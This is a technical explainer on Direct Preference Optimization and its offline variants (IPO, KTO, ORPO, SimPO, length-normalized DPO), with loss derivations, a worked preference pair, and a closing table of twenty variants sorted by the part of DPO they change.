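# Offline Preference-Optimization Variants and Their Limited Use by Frontier AI Labs

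## How DPO works and what counts as uptake

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., May 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF, but with a single loss function and a fixed dataset of compared answers.

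Researchers later published dozens of variants of DPO, including IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, each changing the loss, the reference model or the data format. Almost all of them make a small change to DPO's loss, which is derived directly from the RLHF objective. Meanwhile, the developers of the strongest models moved toward reinforcement learning, increasingly on problems where a program can check the answer.

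### Pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$, it produces an answer $y$ one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that here means the model in training. Multiplying many small token probabilities is awkward, so practitioners work with log-probabilities. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. It is negative, and closer to zero for more likely answers.

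Pretraining fits these probabilities to an enormous body of text by having the model predict each next token. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A pretrained model continues text well but is bad at answering questions. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

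Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on example answers. SFT trains the model to imitate those answers but provides no signal that one plausible answer is better than another. RLHF adds that signal.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

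1. Contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI used them to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy toward higher scores.

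Reinforcement learning from human feedback worked well enough that contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. But the contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so every method that learns from such preferences is fitting noisy labels.

Turning comparisons into scores requires some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

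$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that either is preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training the reward model minimizes $-\log \sigma$ of the chosen answer $y_w$'s reward minus the rejected answer $y_l$'s reward, averaged over the data. DPO relies on the fact that these predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

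The model has a known weakness, which RLHF and DPO both inherit. A single reward scale implies a consistent ranking, but a group of people may not have one. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people and three answers in which each person is consistent, yet two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No assignment of rewards reproduces these group preferences.

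With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The right-hand term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the policy generates, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to gain reward. Some penalty is necessary because the reward model's scores are unreliable far outside the range of answers it was trained on. Without one, the policy may settle on a single kind of answer that happens to score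 well.

PPO can optimize this objective, but the policy has to generate new text throughout training. The hardware also typically has to run three other models alongside the policy: a reference model, a reward model and a "critic" that estimates expected reward.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation has four steps.

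**Solve for the best policy.** Write the KL penalty as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and divide through by $-\beta$. Maximizing the RLHF objective is then the same as minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over the policy's answers. That expression equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the following distribution, minus a term that does not involve $\pi$:

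$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model's distribution over answers, with each probability scaled up or down according to reward and then renormalized so that the total is one.

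This formula was already known when DPO appeared. It is hard to use because the normalizer $Z(x)$, called the partition function, sums over every possible answer. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{255}$ possible answers exactly 50 tokens long.

**Recover the reward from the policy.** Take logarithms and rearrange:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

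So the reward behind an optimal policy can be read off the policy itself, apart from the intractable $Z(x)$.

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same partition-function term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

**Fit the policy to the data.** What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum, take the negative log-likelihood, and the result is the DPO loss:

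$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function can be written in this form, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. The two may differ by a shift that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

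The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big( \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

Each step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The $\sigma$ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the policy's implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

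DPO and RLHF are therefore equivalent in theory, but they can produce different policies in practice. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy example with three possible answers. The reference model splits its probability between the first two and gives the third none, and the dataset holds one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. RLHF puts all its probability on the first answer. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, so a policy that gives half its probability to the third answer, which nobody has rated, also minimizes the loss. The closed-form solution rules out such a policy because it multiplies by the reference probability, which is zero for the third answer, but the loss depends only on the two answers in the pair.

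### A worked preference pair

Take one prompt with two answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper. Partway through training the log-probabilities are:

| Answer | Tokens | Policy | Reference | Policy minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 60 | −42 | −45 | +3 |
| Rejected | 50 | −50 | −48 | −2 |

The policy now gives the chosen answer about 20 times the probability that the reference model does ($e^3$), and the rejected answer about a seventh ($e^{-2}$). The margin is $3 - (-2) = 5$. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5, whose sigmoid is 0.622, so the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$.

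At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The gradient weight starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.378 for this pair. If the margin reached 50, the weight would be below 0.01, and the pair would have almost no further influence.

Two features of the calculation matter for the variants. First, it does not use token counts, although a log-probability is a sum over tokens and so tends to be lower for longer answers. Second, the loss depends on the margin, not on the absolute level of either log-probability. If the policy had ended up at −47 for the chosen answer and −55 for the rejected one, the differences from the reference would be −2 and −7. The margin would still be 5 and the loss would still be 0.474, even though the *chosen* answer had become less likely than before training.

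### Offline, online and on-policy

Offline training uses only answers collected beforehand, while online training uses new answers that the current policy generates as it learns. DPO as published is offline, while PPO and its newer relative GRPO are online. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that DPO needs no rollouts, which are answers sampled from the model during training.

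On-policy describes the data. An answer is on-policy if it came from the model being trained or a very recent version of it. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data overlaps with the one between online and offline training, but they are not the same. For example, a team could sample answers from its own model on Monday, have them labeled on Tuesday and run DPO on Wednesday. This training is offline, but its data starts out on-policy and becomes less so with every update.

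Rafailov and colleagues described a similar procedure as standard, in which one samples pairs of answers from the reference model, labels them, and then trains. They also expected people to reuse public datasets, whose answers come from other models. They suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers in those datasets, so that it would at least resemble the source of the data.

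The loss function does not determine whether training is offline or online. *Humanline* (2025) includes an offline version of GRPO that treats the chosen and rejected answers of an existing pair as a group of two. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) runs DPO on answers from a generator that periodically receives the latest weights. If the generator receives them after every step, DPO is fully online. So when an online method beats an offline one, the cause may be the fresh data or the loss, and a comparison that changes both cannot separate their effects.

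### Why DPO spread

Cost and convenience explain most of it. DPO has no reward model to train or keep in memory, and no text to generate during training. The reference model is frozen, so one can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, puts at a 50% saving in peak memory. And the code is tiny. For the pair above, it is two lines of Python:

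```python
margin = (-42 + 45) - (-50 + 48)
loss = math.log(1 + math.exp(-0.1 * margin))   # 0.474
```

In early tests, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with each method at its best sampling setting. Human raters comparing the two methods directly picked DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These results showed that a far simpler method could compete with PPO. I would not read them as showing that DPO is the better optimizer, because the models had at most 6 billion parameters, the tasks were narrow, and PPO is notoriously hard to tune.

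DPO's timing helped its adoption. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, many groups outside the big labs were struggling to reproduce RLHF in May 2023, and most supposedly aligned open models had only gone through SFT. DPO still took until about that autumn to catch on, because it needed suitable data and unusually low learning rates. Lambert gave 5e-7 as an example in the December 2023 Interconnects newsletter post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* Once those settings circulated, anyone with a standard training setup and a public dataset could run DPO, then change a term in the loss and run it again.

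### Three grades of uptake

Uptake here means use in training a released model. Citations and software library implementations do not count, since they show interest in a method but not that anyone relied on it.

Uptake of DPO variants comes in three grades. A lab may adopt a whole algorithm, training its model with a variant's loss as published. It may adopt one ingredient, for example by running ordinary DPO but dividing each log-probability by the answer's length. Or it may adopt nothing from the variants, which includes training with plain DPO. A model trained with the 2023 loss is a success for Rafailov and colleagues, but it isn't evidence for the dozens of papers that set out to improve on their method.

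The middle grade is the hardest to judge. Length normalization is a simple idea that several people could have had independently, so a resemblance between a lab's recipe and a paper is weak evidence of uptake unless the lab cites the paper or reports testing it. Closed labs do not publish their recipes, so any of the three grades could apply to them.

The remaining questions are whether the variants produce different models when the starting model, data and tuning effort are the same, and whether labs, especially frontier labs, used them. These are separate questions, because a better variant could go unused if labs had already moved to online training, and one that is no better could still be popular because it saves memory.

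Lambert, who has trained several of the open models discussed here, thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. Lambert also describes DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one. This is an informed practitioner's opinion, and the variant papers' own results, taken at face value, suggest otherwise.

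## The best-known variants and what each one changes

IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO each address a specific fault in DPO. IPO addresses a penalty that can stop working, KTO addresses the need for paired answers, ORPO addresses the separate training stages, and SimPO addresses a mismatch between what DPO rewards and how models generate text.

The worked pair from the previous section shows how the losses differ. Its log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model are −42 and −45 for the 60-token chosen answer, and −50 and −48 for the 50-token rejected one. Call the margin $h$:

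$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} = 3 - (-2) = 5$$

The DPO loss is then $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, or 0.474 with $\beta = 0.1$. The other losses use different scales, so a lower number doesn't mean a better method. A more useful comparison is which way each loss pushes the policy and when it stops.

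### IPO

Identity preference optimization (IPO) first appeared in October 2023. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model can lose all its force. Their argument starts by writing the objective in terms of preference probabilities instead of rewards:

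$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\, \Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big) - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the model that generated the answers being compared, and $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, this objective has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

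Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.33% increases them as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so no finite penalty can offset them, and the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Real datasets are prone to this problem because they hold few labels per pair, so an answer that 80% of people prefer will often have won every comparison.

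RLHF is less exposed to this problem because its reward model underfits in practice. Fitting such labels perfectly would require infinite rewards, but underfitting keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' fix is to make $\Psi$ the identity function, hence the name. The policy then maximizes its plain win rate against $\mu$, which can't exceed 1, minus the penalty. A win rate is well defined even when a group's preferences run in a circle, so IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. On a dataset of pairs, the objective becomes a squared error:

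$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5, which the worked pair has already reached. The IPO loss and its gradient are therefore zero, so this pair produces no further update. DPO still increases the margin, with a gradient weight of 0.378. If the margin grew to 8, IPO would reduce it toward 5, while DPO would keep increasing it with a weight of 0.31.

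In the paper's simplest example, there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a 50% probability, and everyone prefers the first. DPO moves all the probability to the first answer at any value of $\beta$. IPO gives it 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$, so $\tau$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

IPO needs the same preference pairs and reference model as DPO, so it doesn't reduce data or memory requirements. The case for it is theoretical. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it only on toy problems with three or four possible answers, and left language models to future work. They trained for 18,000 steps on a handful of comparisons, whereas people typically train a language model on each pair one to three times. The paper acknowledges that stopping early also limits drift from the reference model, so DPO's flaw may matter less in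 practice than it would if training continued indefinitely. IPO's fixed target is also crude, because it requires the same total margin for a pair of ten-token answers as for a pair of thousand-token ones.

IPO's seven authors all worked at Google DeepMind, so work on DPO variants was not confined to academia. Researchers at a frontier lab had analyzed DPO closely within months of its publication. This isn't evidence of adoption, since a lab's researchers publish many methods that its products never use. IPO had some influence on research into online training. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm that treats preference learning as a game between policies.

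### KTO

DPO learns only from comparisons, but products more often collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from these single ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues at Stanford University and the startup Contextual AI introduced the method in *KTO* (2024).

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* describes a simplified offline version of PPO that gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. Surprisingly, it matched DPO on six of seven models, falling behind only on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. This encouraged the development of KTO because it suggested that a simple good-or-bad label might carry enough information if the loss had the right shape.

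For that shape they turned to prospect theory, the account of decisions under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with monetary gambles. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Their sensitivity fades further from that point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. KTO applies this to the log-ratio of one answer, $r = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$:

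$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big(\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big)$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad answers. $\lambda_y$ is whichever of these weights applies, and it only keeps the loss from going negative.

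Suppose $z_0 = 1$, with both weights at 1 and $\beta = 0.1$. The chosen answer in the worked pair has $r = 3$, so its value is $\sigma(0.2) = 0.550$ and its loss is 0.450. The rejected answer has $r = -2$, so its value is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ and its loss is 0.426. Neither loss depends on the other answer, so the two answers could have come from different prompts.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require slow sampling from the policy during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace any negative result with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They also don't backpropagate through $z_0$, so it only shifts where the sigmoid flattens out.

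KTO still uses a reference model, and estimating $z_0$ takes an extra forward pass, but a batch of single answers uses less memory than a batch of as many pairs. KTO can handle unbalanced data if one adjusts the weights. With ten bad answers for every good one, the recommended setting is $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. In one test on Llama-7B, KTO outperformed DPO even after 90% of the good answers were discarded.

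The psychology is the weakest part of the argument for KTO. Tversky and Kahneman's median participant weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO weights them equally by default, and its recommended range, after correcting for unbalanced data, gives gains equal or greater weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the original value curve with a sigmoid because the original was numerically unstable. The result is close to an ordinary classifier of good and bad answers with a loss that levels off at both ends.

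Because of that leveling off, KTO ignores many mislabeled answers, but also correct ones that are hard to learn. If the policy gives a desirable answer a log-ratio 50 below the reference point, the gradient weight is only 0.007, whereas DPO would give a pair with a margin of −50 a weight of 0.993. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may underfit as a result, and they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

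The KTO paper mostly tested the method on preference pairs, treating the preferred answer in each as "good" and the rejected one as "bad". It calls this assumption naive, and it is, because a rejected answer may be good and merely lose to a better one. The results also depend heavily on settings. On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO scored 52.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, against 44.1 for DPO. Halving $\lambda_D$, the weight on good answers, cut KTO's score to 30.5, a drop more than twice as large as the gap between the two methods. The paper concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

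### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) folds preference training into SFT, with no reference model. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), of KAIST in South Korea, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers in a preference dataset and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. SFT teaches a model the general style of a domain, which good and bad answers share, and doesn't penalize the bad ones. ORPO adds a mild penalty for them.

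They first define an answer's average probability per token, $P_\theta$, and its odds:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The number of tokens in the answer is $|y|$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left(-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

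The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second favors the chosen answer over the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In the worked pair, the chosen answer's average log-probability is $-42/60 = -0.7$, so $P_\theta$ is 0.497 and the odds are 0.986. The rejected answer's average is $-50/50 = -1$, so its $P_\theta$ is 0.368 and its odds are 0.582. The log of the odds ratio is 0.528, which makes the odds-ratio term 0.464. The SFT term is 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$, as in the Mistral experiments, the total loss is 0.746, of which the preference term contributes only 6%, because ORPO is mostly SFT by design. The SFT term also works directly against likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability that DPO can cause.

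ORPO trains on ordinary preference pairs. It needs two forward passes per pair, while standard DPO needs four because it also runs both answers through the reference model. DPO can avoid some of the extra passes by storing the reference log-probabilities, but ORPO also skips the earlier SFT stage.

The odds are harder to justify. Hong and colleagues describe them as how much more likely the model is to produce an answer than not to produce it, but $P_\theta$ is a per-token average. The probability of the whole chosen answer is $e^{-42}$. When whole-answer probabilities are that small, $1 - P$ is practically 1 and the odds ratio reduces to a plain ratio of probabilities, so the odds make a difference only because of the averaging. Hong and colleagues also misread the gradient, which contains the factor $1/(1-P_\theta)$. They write that this factor strengthens the update when an answer's likelihood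 is low, but it grows as the likelihood rises. Here it is 1.99 for the chosen answer and 1.58 for the rejected one.

The better argument for ORPO's odds ratio is practical. "ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" predicts that a plain probability ratio will suppress rejected answers too strongly when a model hasn't yet adapted to the domain, and that an odds ratio will suppress them more gently. The paper illustrates this with probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A language model's token probabilities aren't distributed that way, but an ablation in the paper also supports the prediction.

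The ORPO experiments were small, with no model above 7 billion parameters and only SFT, PPO and DPO for comparison. The DPO baseline on Llama-2 produced output too poor for Hong and colleagues to evaluate. They treat this as evidence for ORPO, but a badly configured baseline is at least as likely an explanation. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) later found, in *SimPO*, that ORPO worked better when it started from a model that had already gone through SFT, which weakens the case for training in a single stage.

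ORPO's two main changes, dropping the reference model and adding an SFT term, also appear in contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which came out of work on machine translation. *RainbowPO* (2024), which sets out a common framework for these methods, points out the similarity. CPO differs in using total log-probabilities instead of per-token odds.

### SimPO

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model, but keeps preference training as a separate stage after SFT. Meng and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Princeton University observed that DPO rewards an answer for being more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, although the reference model is not used to generate text. An answer can therefore have a high DPO reward and still be unlikely. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by its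 implicit reward, the model gave the rejected answer a higher average log-probability than the preferred one.

SimPO makes the average log-probability itself the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log P_w - \beta \log P_l - \gamma\big)$$

Here $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers' average probabilities per token, defined as in ORPO, so their logarithms are the average log-probabilities. The constant $\beta$ scales the rewards. The new constant $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

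With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the rewards for the worked pair are $2 \times (-0.7) = -1.4$ and $2 \times (-1) = -2$. The chosen answer leads by 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the target, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(-0.4) = 0.913$. Once the lead passes 1, training still increases it, but with a weight that falls below one half and continues to shrink, whereas IPO would start to reduce the lead at that point.

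The DPO loss turns out to contain a margin as well. Its terms can be rearranged into

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_\theta - \beta \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. The term $\beta \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ plays the part of SimPO's $\gamma$. In the worked pair the expression in parentheses is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, the same quantity as before. DPO uses the reference model to set a different margin for every pair, and SimPO replaces them all with one constant. Apart from length normalization, this is the whole difference between the two losses.

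SimPO uses the same preference pairs as DPO. On eight H100 chips, Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less peak memory than with a standard DPO implementation. The memory saving is well below the 50% Lambert gives for storing DPO's reference log-probabilities, probably because a model in training also needs memory for gradients and optimizer state, so a frozen copy adds comparatively little. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model's passes separately.

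SimPO's rationale about generation applies only loosely to chat models. Average log-probability is a standard way to rank finished candidates in beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial answers as it generates. Chat models normally sample one token at a time and never compare whole answers, and Meng and colleagues sampled this way for one of their main benchmarks. They also say that SimPO needs a more rigorous theoretical analysis.

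Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to do this, and the KL divergence they measured stayed fairly small. But SimPO is sensitive to its settings. The best $\gamma$ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across their four main setups, and a later setup used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO's performance collapsed when the model was trained for three epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's usual value.

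The SimPO team's released Llama 3 model improved on chat benchmarks, but its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. Halving the learning rate kept the math score at 77.0% but lost some of the chat gains. Adding an SFT term, as in ORPO, also improved the math score but greatly lowered the chat score.

### Length normalization

ORPO and SimPO both divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. This length normalization doesn't require dropping the reference model. Applied to plain DPO, it gives

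$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\Big(\frac{r_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{r_l}{|y_l|}\Big)\right)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Without dividing by length, longer answers tend to produce larger log-ratios and gradients. Human and AI judges also tend to favor longer answers, so a model trained on their choices can reduce its loss partly by learning to be wordy. Dividing by length makes the loss depend on the average change per token.

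Length normalization also shrinks the log-ratios. In the worked pair, the chosen answer's log-ratio becomes $3/60 = 0.05$ and the rejected answer's becomes $-2/50 = -0.04$, so the margin falls from 5 to 0.09. With DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss would be 0.689, barely different from the 0.693 of an untrained policy. With $\beta = 5$, it is 0.493, close to the ordinary DPO loss. Anyone who added length normalization without raising $\beta$ could easily have concluded that the normalization didn't work.

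This helps explain a footnote in *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models of that name. The team tried SimPO and length-normalized DPO, and chose the latter. In the footnote, they attribute length-normalized DPO to the original DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, and the hyperparameters that made it work to Meng and colleagues. If the footnote is right, Tülu 3 took working hyperparameters from the variant literature, not a new loss. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) later adopted Tülu 3's loss, with $\beta = 5$.

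Length-normalized log-probabilities were already common in beam search, and RRHF, a ranking method from 2023, used them for preference training. The name has also been used for different algorithms. The paper that reports SimPO's collapse attributes "length-normed DPO" to Park and colleagues, but their method, R-DPO, adds a term for the difference in length between the two answers instead of dividing by length.

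Whether length normalization helps seems to depend on the data. Meng and colleagues added it to DPO in two setups built on Mistral 7B and measured win rates, statistically corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. In the first setup, the preference data had a strong length bias, and normalization raised DPO's win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%. SimPO scored 21.5%, so normalization alone closed nearly all of the gap between the two methods. In the second setup, the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths, and normalization lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. Adding SimPO's constant margin to DPO did not help in either setup.

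SimPO seems to need length normalization more than DPO does. Without it, SimPO's win rate in the first setup fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. A plausible reason is that DPO's reference model also assigns lower log-probabilities to longer answers, so subtracting its values removes some of the effect of length. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In *AlphaDPO* (2024), SimPO without length normalization still had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO in three of four settings.

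### Other variants

Surveys organize the remaining variants in different ways. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups studies by research question. A separate 2025 survey with the same title uses four categories: data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. The table below sorts 20 variants by the part of DPO they change, though several would fit in more than one group. SimPO, for example, removes the reference model, normalizes for length and adds a margin.

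| Part changed | Variant | Change to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Loss shape | IPO | Squared error around a fixed target margin |
| | f-DPO | Other measures of drift in place of the usual KL divergence |
| | TDPO | Added control of KL divergence at each token |
| | DPOP | Penalty if the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference |
| Reference model | CPO | No reference model; added SFT term |
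| | ORPO | No reference model; odds-ratio term inside SFT |
| | TR-DPO | Reference model updated during training |
| Length | LN-DPO | Log-ratios divided by number of tokens |
| | R-DPO | Added term for the difference in length |
| | SamPO | Log-ratios computed on equal numbers of sampled tokens |
| | LD-DPO | Less weight on the extra tokens of the longer answer |
| Margin | SimPO | Constant margin; no reference model; length normalization |
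| | ODPO | Larger margin when the chosen answer is much better |
| | AlphaDPO | Margin that adapts to each pair |
| Label noise | cDPO | Assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong |
| | rDPO | Corrects the loss for a known rate of flipped labels |
| | Dr. DPO | Less weight on pairs that look mislabeled |
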